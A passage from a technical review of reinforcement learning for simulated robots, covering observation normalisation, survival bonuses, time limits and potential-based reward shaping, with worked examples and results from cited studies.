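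Freezing the statistics prevents this drift. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests robots such as Hopper with altered body mass and floor friction. It takes its means and variances from a trained PPO model and keeps them fixed, so a given state always has the same representation.

### Effects on scores

*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) tested observation normalisation separately, which Engstrom and colleagues had not done. It compared over 50 design choices, mostly in variants of PPO, by training more than 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks.

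For the experiment on normalisation, Andrychowicz and colleagues drew 2,000 random configurations per task and trained each with three seeds, about 30,000 agents in all. The configurations varied observation normalisation and its clip range, value and advantage normalisation, the learning rate, and PPO's limit on the probability ratio. The researchers then compared the 95th percentile of scores with and without each choice. This percentile approximates the score a user could reach by trying about 20 configurations.

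"What Matters in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?" found that normalising observations was crucial for good performance on every task except Hopper, and it recommends always doing so. It found little evidence that clipping the normalised observations helps, in tests with limits from 1 to 10 and with no clipping, but suggests clipping where a simulator may produce extreme values. The study's score averages the return over the whole of training, so an agent that learned slowly without normalisation would have scored lower even if it ended up just as good.

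Other experiments found a similar effect on the humanoid, but not on every robot. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) found that normalising observations and rewards had a dramatic effect on the humanoid and little effect on Ant. In *Continuous Control With Ensemble Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients* (2021), which uses a relative of DDPG, normalising observations helped significantly only on the humanoid.

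*NASDAQ* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides recent evidence from algorithms based on TD3. It starts from a method that also trains a network to predict the next observation. The method's average prediction loss was about 0.0005 on Hopper and 139 on the humanoid, and inputs with wide ranges caused most of the large losses. In the earlier example, an error of one standard deviation in the velocity adds 10,000 times as much to the loss as one in the angle, so representing the angle well does little to reduce the loss.

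Their remedy computes a mean for each episode and gives recent episodes more weight. It ignores episodes with unusually low returns, so states that occur only in bad falls may be further from the mean. Liu and colleagues also tested normalisation on a version of their algorithm that does not predict observations. Scores on the five Gym tasks are relative to a version of TD3, and scores on the 28 DeepMind Control suite tasks are returns out of 1,000.

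| | Gym, mean | Gym, middle half of scores | Control suite, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 1.29 | 1.35 | 593 |
| Statistics over all past observations | 1.63 | 1.40 | 713 |
| Liu and colleagues' statistics | 1.55 | 1.30 | 744 |

Normalisation clearly helped on the control suite. On Gym, the mean score rose but the average of the middle half of scores hardly changed, which means that much of the gain came from scores outside that range. Liu and colleagues note that the effects of normalising such low-dimensional observations have been little studied.

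The use of observation normalisation still differs between algorithms. *PPO vs. SAC* (2026), which trains a dual-arm space robot, normalises observations for PPO and clips them at 10, but gives SAC the raw observations. Any difference between the two agents may therefore come partly from their inputs.

### Normalising inside the network

SAC trains on old observations from a replay buffer. If a wrapper normalises observations before they are stored, a velocity of 10 enters the buffer as 5 when the running standard deviation is 2, and as 1 once the deviation has grown to 10. The critic then learns from two different descriptions of the same state. *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2024) avoids this by storing raw observations and making the running normaliser the first layer of the network. Stable-Baselines3's SAC also stores raw observations and normalises them when it draws a batch.

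Lee, Hwang and colleagues compared several ways of normalising observations for SAC on difficult humanoid and dog tasks, with five seeds each. The wrapper helped somewhat, but the running normalisation layer inside the network did better. Fixing the statistics after the first 5,000 steps worked slightly less well than the running layer, possibly because the statistics could not adapt as the robot reached new states. Only the running layer performed as well as using statistics computed in advance from an expert's data.

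Layer normalisation of the observations gave little or no benefit. It uses one mean and one spread for all the inputs in an observation, so a large velocity still outweighs a small angle. With only two inputs, the outputs are always −1 and 1, which removes the angle's value.

SimbaV2, the later design by Lee and colleagues, normalises each input with running statistics and then scales the whole observation to length 1. Scaling alone would turn both [1, 0] and [2, 0] into [1, 0], hiding the fact that one deviation is twice as large as the other. SimbaV2 therefore appends a constant of 3 before scaling, so the two observations become [0.32, 0, 0.95] and [0.55, 0, 0.83]. Without the constant, its average score fell from 0.892 to 0.810, about the same as its score without any scaling to length 1. The error margins overlap slightly, but the result suggests that the size of a deviation carries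 useful information.

Normalising the hidden layers is separate from normalising observations, but its benefits also depend on the algorithm. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it either raised PPO's performance or made its runs more consistent. It did not make SAC's runs more consistent, and sometimes made them less so. Both algorithms kept their default settings, so SAC might have benefited from different ones.

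### Evidence on behaviour

There is little evidence on how normalising observations affects behaviour rather than score. Andrychowicz and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Lee, Hwang and colleagues based their comparisons on returns, and robots can earn similar returns with different gaits or different responses to a push. Claims about how magnified disturbances and clipped extremes affect a trained robot therefore rest mainly on the arithmetic above and on practical reports such as the one from the running competition.

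*NFQ2.0* (2025) trains a controller for CartPole and measures how quickly and steadily the controller balances the pole. Recalculating the normalisation after every episode, or after every tenth episode up to the fiftieth, made no significant difference to either measure. The paper suggests that the network adapts to the new statistics in the updates between episodes. A deployed robot usually has a fixed network, which cannot adapt this way.

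*DC-Ada* (Alqithami, 2026) tested fixed policies on simulated teams of robots whose sensors differed from those in training. Updating the normalisation statistics during deployment gave the most robust reward in a warehouse task. In a mapping task, the unmodified policy earned the most reward, but the paper's own method, which searches for a small transformation of each robot's observations, most clearly improved how often the teams completed the task.

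## Why do a constant bonus and the end of an episode matter so much?

Subtracting the mean from an observation only changes the units of the policy's inputs. Adding a constant to every reward, or subtracting one, can change which behaviour is best. Suppose a designer adds $b$ to the reward at every step. Over an episode of $N$ steps, the return rises by

$$b + \gamma b + \dots + \gamma^{N-1} b = b\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}$$

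If the task never ends, every policy gains the same amount, $b/(1-\gamma)$, so their ranking doesn't change. But if the robot's actions decide when the episode ends, the gain depends on $N$. A positive $b$ then favours policies that prolong the episode, and a negative $b$ favours policies that end it early. SAC's entropy bonus has the same effect.

Suppose an agent's only reward is a constant amount per step, discounted by 0.99. If that reward is −1, falling on the first step gives a return of −1 and carrying on forever gives −100, so the best policy is to fall immediately. If the reward is +1, standing still forever gives a return of 100, while falling immediately gives 1.

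A constant bonus can also change which way of moving earns the higher return. Suppose a Hopper can either throw itself forward at 3 metres per second and fall after 30 steps, ending the episode, or creep along at 0.5 metres per second without falling. If the reward is speed alone and the discount factor is 0.99, the dive earns a return of about 78 and creeping earns 50. Adding a bonus of 1 per step raises these returns to about 104 and 150.

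A constant penalty per step can also hinder learning even when it doesn't change the best policy. If Hopper's reward were its speed minus 1, hopping at 2 metres per second would earn a return of 100, far more than falling would. But early in training, an agent that staggers along at 0.3 metres per second loses 0.7 on every step. It can raise its return by falling sooner, so it may never learn to hop.

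### What a robot earns by standing still

The table lists the reward terms for three standard robots. The numbers come from the *Hopper*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* pages of Gymnasium, which the Farama Foundation maintains. Ant has eight motors and the humanoid has 17.

| | Hopper | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus per step while upright | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Weight on forward speed | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
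| Weight on squared torques | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Highest effort cost per step | 0.003 | 4 | 0.27 |
| Weight on squared contact forces | none | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |
| Standing still for 1,000 steps, before costs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Moving at 1 metre per second for 1,000 steps, before costs | 2,000 | 2,000 | 6,250 |

The humanoid's bonus equals the reward for running at 4 metres per second. A humanoid walking at 1 metre per second gets 80% of its score from not falling. It can score about 5,000 without taking a step, which looks respectable beside Hopper's scores. Lower scores are even less informative. In the comparison of PPO and TRPO by Engstrom and colleagues, the best average on the humanoid was 1,030. A robot would earn the same by standing still for 206 steps, about three seconds, and then falling over.

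On Hopper, standing still earns about a quarter of Gymnasium's listed reward threshold of 3,800. Gymnasium returns the reward terms separately at each step, so a user can plot the forward term alone.

Ant's effort cost can exceed its bonus. Torques chosen uniformly at random give an average effort cost of 1.33 per step, so an untrained Ant that goes nowhere loses about 0.33 per step while it stays upright. It can raise its return by ending the episode or by moving its legs less. With the motors off, it keeps nearly all of the bonus as long as its torso stays between 0.2 and 1 metre high. The contact cost is small, at most 0.039 per step, because Gymnasium clips each of the 78 force readings to between −1 and 1.

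Version 5 of these environments corrected two errors in the rewards, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*. One was that earlier versions gave the bonus on every step, even when the robot had just fallen. Version 5 gives it only while the robot counts as upright. By default the episode ends with the fall, so the robot loses only one bonus per fall, which is 1 for Hopper and Ant and 5 for the humanoid. The Farama Foundation reports that learning became faster.

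Version 5's other correction is to include the contact cost for both the humanoid and Ant. In version 4, a bug set this cost to zero for the humanoid, and Ant left it out unless the user asked for it. In a GitHub discussion copied on the site Lightrun, one of the developers conceded that the team had overlooked how removing the cost from Ant would affect returns. The cost can lower Ant's score by at most 39 points an episode, but scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable.

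Version 5 also lets users load their own robots, but users must then choose what counts as a fall. For the OP3, a small humanoid, the Farama Foundation sets the permitted torso height to between 0.275 and 0.5 metres. With the humanoid's default range of 1 to 2 metres, every OP3 episode would end on its first step, whatever the policy.

### When a fall costs only ten points

The bonus has so much influence because a robot that falls loses all later bonuses. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, removed that loss. In their endless versions of the MuJoCo tasks, a robot that falls loses 10 points, returns to its starting position and continues to collect reward. They trained agents on the original and endless versions for three million steps, with ten runs each, and tested all of them for 10,000 steps in the endless version.

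| Humanoid | Reward per step | Falls in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, trained with episodes that end at a fall | 5.67 | 0.4 |
| TD3, trained on the endless task | 7.92 | 112 |
| SAC, trained with episodes that end at a fall | 6.16 | 1.4 |
| SAC, trained on the endless task | 8.01 | 164 |

Going by the weights in the first table, the TD3 humanoid that almost never fell moved at only a little over 0.5 metres per second. The one trained on the endless task averaged about 2.4 metres per second and fell about every 90 steps. If the first humanoid fell in training, it would have lost all its future reward, worth about 570 at a discount of 0.99, whereas the second lost 10 points and the time it needed to get back up to speed. A random policy earns about 4.6 per step in the endless task, so the first humanoid earned only 23% more per step than a random policy.

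Wan and colleagues also varied the penalty for a fall. Raising it from 1 to 100 cut the TD3 humanoid's falls from 275 to 5.5 and increased its reward per step, not counting the penalty, from 6.21 to 7.78. The policy trained with the higher penalty got more reward and fell less, so it would have scored higher under the low penalty too. Training with the low penalty therefore reached a worse policy, even though frequent falling was not optimal under that penalty. The effect depends on the algorithm. With PPO, the higher penalty reduced the humanoid's reward from 7.66 to 6.28.

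### Subtracting the mean reward

Subtracting the mean reward adds a constant $b$ to the reward at every step, where $b$ is minus the mean. If a Hopper stands still and earns 1 on every step, the mean is 1, so every normalised reward is 0 and the robot earns no more by staying upright than by falling and ending the episode.

Subtracting the average reward can also make falling the better choice. Suppose the robot has averaged 3 per step, and a cautious gait would earn 2.5. After subtraction, the gait earns −0.5 per step, for a total of −50 if the robot keeps it up, while falling immediately earns about −0.5. Under the original reward, the gait earns a total of 250 and the fall less than 3.

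Where rewards are negative, subtracting the mean has the opposite effect. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent on a grid that loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal. The mean is −1, so subtracting it makes every reward zero and leaves the agent no reason to go to the goal. If larger penalties on some squares bring the mean to −1.5, an ordinary step earns +0.5 after subtraction, so the agent does better by wandering than by finishing.

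This is why the reward normalisers in Stable-Baselines3 and Gymnasium divide rewards without shifting them. In a discussion of OpenAI's earlier Baselines library, copied on Lightrun, a contributor explains that if all rewards are 1, the agent has an incentive to stay alive, whereas if they are all 0, it has none. Notes on a 2017 talk by John Schulman, hosted on uithub, also recommend scaling rewards but not shifting them.

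PPO subtracts the mean advantage from every advantage in a batch. This leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged at the start of an update, because the agent's choice of action does not affect the number subtracted. Subtracting a constant from every reward is different because it changes the return by an amount that depends on how long the episode lasts.

Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't fix another problem caused by a constant offset. Schaul and colleagues point out that the offset forces the critic to estimate the time until the episode ends. If the offset is large, that estimate can outweigh everything else the critic has to learn.

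Some researchers do subtract the mean. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2021), in *TAAC*, present an algorithm that can repeat its previous action, and train it on 14 tasks. Their normaliser computes

$$\tilde r = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r-m_1}{\sqrt{m_2-m_1^2}},\,-c,\,c\right)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are moving averages of the reward and its square, and $c$ is 1 or 5. They applied it to ten tasks but not to Hopper, Ant, Walker2d or HalfCheetah, because they found these walking and running tasks "extremely sensitive to reward definition". For Hopper, Ant and Walker2d, the survival bonus is a likely reason. It can't be the reason for HalfCheetah, whose episodes do not end when the robot falls. There, subtracting a constant would leave the best policy unchanged, though clipping could still alter it. Yu and colleagues do not report what happened when they normalised these rewards.

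### Reward centering in endless tasks

In an endless task, subtracting the mean leaves the order of the policies unchanged and can make learning much easier. Naik and colleagues call this reward centering. They write the value of a state as

$$V(s) = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma} + \tilde V(s)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward per step and $\tilde V$ is the value computed from centred rewards. The first term is the same for every state, so it does not help the agent choose between actions.

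They illustrate this with a loop of three states, A, B and C, in which only the step from A to B earns a reward, of 3, so the average reward is 1. At a discount of 0.99, the ordinary values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99, and a critic with an error of 2% could easily get their order wrong. The centred values are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

If the agent learns only from its current policy, a running average of its rewards is a good estimate of $\bar r$. Algorithms such as SAC also learn from old data, and the average of that data describes earlier policies. Naik and colleagues therefore adjust the estimate with the critic's own error:

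$$\delta = r - \bar r + \gamma \tilde V(s') - \tilde V(s), \qquad \bar r \leftarrow \bar r + \eta\,\alpha\,\delta$$

Here $\alpha$ is the critic's learning rate, and $\eta$ sets the learning rate of $\bar r$ relative to $\alpha$. If rewards keep exceeding the critic's predictions, $\bar r$ rises.

Wan and colleagues tested how much an offset matters in their endless tasks by adding 100 to every reward. At a discount of 0.99, this adds 10,000 to every value but does not change the best policy. After training, they subtracted the 100 and measured how much each agent's lead over a random policy had shrunk.

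| | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −54% | −70% | −21% | −28% |
| Humanoid | −106% | −132% | −114% | −46% |

A loss of more than 100% means the agent ended up worse than random. The objective had not changed, so the entire drop in performance came from learning.

Centering removed the harm caused by the offset. It also helped with the original rewards, especially on the humanoid, where it increased the lead over a random policy by 103% for DDPG, 110% for TD3, 58% for SAC and 13% for PPO. On Hopper the gains were between 3% and 11%. The humanoid's bonus of 5 per step, which adds about 500 to its values, may explain part of the difference. Averages over all 15 tasks are less reliable. SAC's average gain was 158%, but it falls to about 7% without one swimming robot task.

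These results don't carry over to the standard versions of Hopper and the humanoid, in which a fall ends the episode. Centering the rewards there would remove the incentive to stay upright.

### Falls and time limits

An episode can also end because time has run out, and the critic should treat this differently from a fall. After a fall there is no more reward to come, so the critic's target is the last reward alone. A time limit usually interrupts a robot that could have gone on earning, so the target should include the estimated value of the next state:

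$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{after a fall (termination)}\\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit (truncation)}\end{cases}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a Hopper agent that earns a steady reward of 3 per step has a value of 300. If a time limit ends the episode at step 1,000, the correct target for that step is $3 + 0.99 \times 300 = 300$. If the code treats the time limit as a fall, it leaves out the future value and the target is 3.

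The critic can't learn to predict that drop, because Hopper's observations don't include the time. The same posture and speed can occur at step 500, with a return of about 298 still to come, and at step 1,000, with a return of 3. At best, the critic can predict the average, which is about 270 over episodes of 1,000 steps and about 206 over episodes of 300.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the right way to treat a time limit depends on what the designer wants. If only the reward before the limit counts, the limit is part of the task and the agent needs to know how much time is left. In one of their examples, the agent can wait, which earns 0, or jump, which earns 1 but then gives a reward of −1 on every later step. The best policy is to jump at the last moment, which is impossible if the agent doesn't know the time left. If the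 designer wants behaviour that continues indefinitely, the limit is only a way to restart the agent occasionally, and the critic should still add the value of the next state when the limit is reached.

Pardo and colleagues tested the first case with PPO on 19 simulated control tasks, using ten random seeds each. One version of the agent received the remaining time as an extra input. At a discount of 0.99, ordinary PPO often matched this version at first and then levelled off, for example on Walker2d and the humanoid. They attribute this to the robots falling less as they improve, so that more episodes end at the time limit and the critic's targets become less consistent. Without discounting, ordinary PPO often did far worse, because the return then depends even more on the time left.

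The clock changed the agent's behaviour as well as its scores. On Hopper with a limit of 300 steps, the agent with a clock learned to leap forward just before the end, gaining distance because the fall would come too late to count. The agent without a clock did not learn to do this and, when trained without discounting, stayed in place to collect the survival bonus, even though hopping would have earned more. The bonus gave it some reward for standing still, and the inconsistent targets probably kept it from learning to do better.

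For behaviour meant to continue indefinitely, Pardo and colleagues corrected the target and trained PPO on Hopper and Walker2d in episodes of 300 steps, then tested it in episodes of up to a million steps. The corrected agent clearly outperformed ordinary PPO, even when ordinary PPO had trained in episodes of 1,000 steps. They also report that a Hopper agent trained in episodes of only 200 steps hopped for at least a million steps, or more than two hours of simulated time.

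In the third task, which had no falls, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another, earning a reward of 1 for each. The agents trained for 50 steps at a time, usually enough to reach one target, and were then tested for 1,000 steps. Corrected PPO reached far more targets than ordinary PPO. Ordinary PPO had learned from episodes in which reward stopped soon after the first target, so its critic undervalued being in a good position for the next one.

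The correction also matters for algorithms that reuse old data. Pardo and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which an agent on a grid learned more slowly the larger its replay buffer was. They found the same problem when they treated time limits as real endings, but when they used the corrected target, the agent learned much faster and the size of the buffer made almost no difference. As an agent improves, it reaches the time limit less often and in different places, so old data contains endings that no longer match its behaviour.

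Gymnasium reports termination and truncation as separate signals, but not all libraries use the distinction, which potential-based shaping also needs. Stable-Baselines3 uses the correct target for PPO, and its replay buffer separates time limits from falls for SAC and TD3. CleanRL's PPO script for continuous control merges the two signals and assumes that no reward follows either one. A Hopper agent trained with that script therefore learns the averaged value of about 270 from the example above, while one trained with Stable-Baselines3 can learn the correct value of 300.

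None of the three shows the agent the elapsed time by default, although Gymnasium has an optional wrapper that does. A Stable-Baselines3 agent therefore trains to hop indefinitely, while the benchmark counts only the first 1,000 steps. On Hopper this mismatch has little effect on the score, because a leap at the end adds only a few points to a total in the thousands.

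## When is a shaping reward safe, and does it stay safe in training?

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An untrained agent almost never reaches a distant goal by chance, so in their first experiments they also rewarded it for riding towards the goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

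When the bicycle rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets 60 metres closer to the goal during half of each lap and 60 metres further away during the other half. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for each metre it moves closer and no penalty for moving away, each lap yields 60. Riding straight to a goal a kilometre away yields 1,000 in total, while 17 laps yield 1,020, and the agent can keep circling.

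The bonus had changed the objective, so a better learning algorithm would only have made the agent circle more reliably. Direct shaping, which gives extra reward for being in a certain state or taking a certain action, always carries this risk, but one kind of added reward avoids it.

### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start by giving every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. Minus the distance to the goal is a common choice. On each step from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives the extra reward

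$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In potential-based shaping, the agent gains extra reward by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses that reward if it goes back. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward does not change which policies are optimal.

The shortest proof adds up the extra reward over $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

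Arriving at $s_1$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and leaving it subtracts the same amount, so the two cancel, as they do at every later state before the last. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the last state's term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Every policy's return then changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts, so the order of the policies stays the same.

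In the course slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) derives the same result from the equations that define the optimal values. For any policy, shaping lowers both $V(s)$ and $Q(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$. A nearly optimal policy therefore stays nearly optimal, and the advantage $Q - V$ does not change. Without discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches a final state with zero potential.

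The cancellation holds whatever else the agent maximises. In SAC, shaping changes every policy's total of reward and entropy by the same $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the optimal policy stays the same even at a fixed temperature, where rescaling the reward would change it. Multiplying a potential by a constant gives another potential, so the weight of the shaping term doesn't affect the optimal policy either.

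The best policy also stays the same when the potential is badly wrong. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model's estimates of progress as potentials and checks the theorem on a task with three states. The largest task reward was 1, and deliberately misleading potentials 10 to 20 times that size left the best policy unchanged.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other bonus depending only on the state, action and next state changes the optimal policy in some task. A designer who knows nothing about the task's transitions or rewards therefore cannot be sure that such a bonus is safe. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds the usual exception for rescaling the task reward and stresses that the converse does not mean every other bonus does harm in every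 task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the larger set of reward changes that are safe in one particular task. Bahrpeyma also describes methods that use the agent's history, such as one that subtracts every bonus again before the episode ends.

Current robotics research uses the theorem to make learned rewards safer. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) trains a model to estimate a robot's progress on a manipulation task, then uses the estimate as a potential. In theory, the best policy is then the same as if the only reward were 1 for finishing the task. Rewards written by language models often lack this form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies such rewards and does not claim that they preserve the optimal policy.

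### One loop under two rewards

An agent starts 4 metres from a goal and moves 1 metre per step. Reaching the goal gives a task reward of 10, and the discount factor is 0.99. The agent can go straight to the goal or repeatedly take two steps towards it and two steps back.

One designer adds a bonus of 1 for every metre of approach. Another uses potential-based shaping, with the negative of the distance as the potential. Over the four steps of a lap, the first designer's agent receives 1, 1, 0 and 0, while the second's receives 1.03, 1.02, −0.97 and −0.96. The table gives the discounted totals.

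| | Bonus for approach only | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| One lap | 1.99 | 0.16 |
| Ten laps | 16.7 | 1.3 |
| Laps for ever | 50.5 | 4.0 |
| Straight to the goal, shaping only | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Straight to the goal, with the task reward | 13.6 | 13.7 |

With the approach bonus, looping for ever earns almost four times as much as reaching the goal. With potential-based shaping, a lap still earns a little, but the total never exceeds 4.0. The agent gets the same 4.0 by going straight to the goal, where it also collects the task reward. The theorem ensures that looping earns no more shaping reward in the long run than any other behaviour, but as Bahrpeyma points out, it does not make every loop worth zero.

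The example also shows why the converse holds only under its condition. A designer who knows the task can sometimes use an unsafe bonus without changing the best policy. With the approach bonus and a task reward of 100, for instance, going straight to the goal would earn about 101 in total, while looping could earn at most about 51.

Giving a bonus only once prevents it from accumulating, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that it can still change which route the agent prefers. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 5 the first time it touches a marker beside the route. If a ten-step detour to the marker loses less than 1 in discounted reward by delaying the goal, the agent earns more by taking it.

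### What happens when the episode ends

If an episode ends, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ does not shrink to zero. It depends on the final state, which the agent can influence, so it can change the optimal policy. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. One has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of zero, and at a discount of 0.99, the agent earns 990 with shaping for choosing the first and 109.9 for the second, although it should choose the second because its task reward is higher.

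Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends, which makes the shaping total $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every episode. Removing the shaping reward on the last step is not enough, because the same gap in potential could occur one step earlier.

It is easy to miss the mistake of giving the final state a nonzero potential. In the three-state check by Hounwanou and colleagues, a constant potential of 1 changed the value of the best policy from 0.90 to 0.71. The value would have been −0.10 if the final state had a potential of zero, so the final state must have kept its potential of 1. The same policy remained best under every potential they tried, but a potential of −3 in the final state would have made never finishing the better choice.

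At a time limit, the right potential depends on the library. If the code adds the critic's estimate there, as in Stable-Baselines3, a correct estimate already contains $-\Phi(s')$, so the state should keep its ordinary potential, which cancels that term. The potential should be zero if the code adds nothing, as in CleanRL's PPO script.

The survival bonus from the previous section is potential-based shaping that breaks this rule. The shaping formula gives a bonus of $b$ per step if every state has the potential $-b/(1-\gamma)$. For Hopper's bonus of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the potential is −100 and each step receives $0.99\times(-100)+100 = 1$. Under Grześ's rule, the step on which the robot falls would have to receive 100, which would make up for all the bonuses the robot loses by falling. Hopper doesn't give this reward, so its bonus favours staying upright.

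### Shaping as a first guess at the values

The theorem leaves open whether shaping helps. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains where the help comes from in Q-learning, an algorithm that in its simplest form keeps a table with one estimate for each action in each state. He compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every entry. After the same experience, both make the same correction:

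$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The first learner gets the potentials from its reward, and the second gets them from its table. The two tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. If the learners choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, as nearly all do, they behave identically.

A potential is a first guess at the value of each state, and the ideal guess is the optimal value itself. In an experiment by Ng and colleagues, an agent crossed a grid with a reward of −1 per step, and each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time. One potential they used was minus the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8, which roughly equals the total reward the agent can expect on the way there.

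A poor guess can make learning slower than no guess. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that if the initial values are too low, the time needed to find a goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In tasks without randomness, values that are too high keep that growth polynomial, because the agent lowers its estimate of each action it tries and moves on to the others.

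That may be why adding a constant to the potential matters in practice. It raises every initial value by the same amount without changing how the policies rank. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial values and the size of the task rewards, and that adding a constant can make shaping more effective.

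Bahrpeyma warns against extending Wiewiora's result to neural networks without qualification. Changing a network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others, so the two learners no longer match exactly. The choice of potential still matters with neural networks. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, trained SAC on a version of Hopper that hides the angle of the thigh joint. Plain SAC performed less than half as well as an agent with all the sensors. They then used recordings of an agent that had more information to estimate an upper limit on each state's value, and used that limit as the potential. Across several simulated robot tasks, this did better than no shaping and better than potentials from methods that ignored the missing information. In theory, the optimal policy is the same under all these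 potentials, so the gains came from changes in how the agent learned.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The theorem concerns the discounted total over a whole episode, whereas an agent learns from single steps and short stretches of experience. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, split the shaping reward for one step into two parts:

$$F(s,s') = \big(\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big) + (\gamma-1)\,\Phi(s')$$

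The first part measures progress. The second is a small amount the agent receives even if it doesn't move, and it is positive when the potential is negative. In the loop example, an agent that stands still 4 metres from the goal earns 0.04 per step. Its discounted total never exceeds 4.0, as the theorem requires. But its undiscounted total over 1,000 steps is 40, while an agent that goes straight to the goal collects about 14, including the task reward. A user who plots undiscounted training reward would conclude that standing still was the better policy.

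**Imperfect critics.** An exact critic would remove the effect of shaping on PPO altogether. With shaping, the correct value of a state is $V - \Phi$, and the comparison between reward and expectation becomes

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\big(V(s')-\Phi(s')\big) - \big(V(s)-\Phi(s)\big) = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The potentials cancel, so the advantages are the same as without shaping. Shaping can help or harm only through the critic's errors. Early in training, when the critic's estimates are close to zero, a step towards the goal in the loop example gives a signal of 1.03 immediately. Without shaping, the agent would get no signal until it happened to reach the goal. Later the critic has to learn $V-\Phi$, which is easy if the potential is a good guess at $V$. The critic cannot learn this difference exactly if the potential depends on something missing from the observations,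 such as the robot's position on a map.

The theorem also doesn't determine which states the agent visits during training. If a wall stands between the agent and the goal, a potential based on straight-line distance rewards the agent for walking up to the wall. To get around it, the agent has to move away from the goal and lose potential, and it experiences only that loss from the detour until it finds the way round. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) call the damage from a bad potential limited because the optimal policy does not change, but this doesn't help if training ends before the agent finds that policy.

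**Normalised and clipped rewards.** VecNormalize divides the task reward and the shaping reward by the same number, so the shaping rewards still approximately cancel while that number changes slowly. Clipping can break this cancellation. Suppose the potential is the height of a block in centimetres, and a wrapper clips every reward to between −1 and 1. A robot that lifts the block by 1 centimetre per step for 30 steps earns about 30. When it drops the block, it should lose 30 but loses only 1, so it gains about 29 each time it lifts and drops the block. VecNormalize's own clipping limit of 10 would not make this particular loop profitable. Such frequent drops would raise the standard deviation it divides by, so the normalised penalty would be between −3 and −4 and would not be clipped.

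Many recent methods learn the potential during training, so it changes over time. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem to changing potentials in 2012, provided that the potential value used when the agent arrives in a state is also used when it next leaves. Bahrpeyma points out that a replay buffer makes this condition easy to violate. For example, an agent might stand still in a state when its potential is −4, and the potential might later rise to −2. If the code updates only the arrival term, the stored step gets a shaping reward of 2.02 instead of 0.04. Updating both terms restores the cancellation, but the critic then has to learn from a reward that keeps changing.

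### Three reward designs for a running humanoid

Most early tests of potential-based shaping used grids or simple balancing tasks. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tested it on a simulation of the MIT Humanoid, a robot with 18 joints. They fixed the arms and trained PPO to control the ten leg joints, running 4,096 simulated robots in parallel for a total of about 98 million steps.

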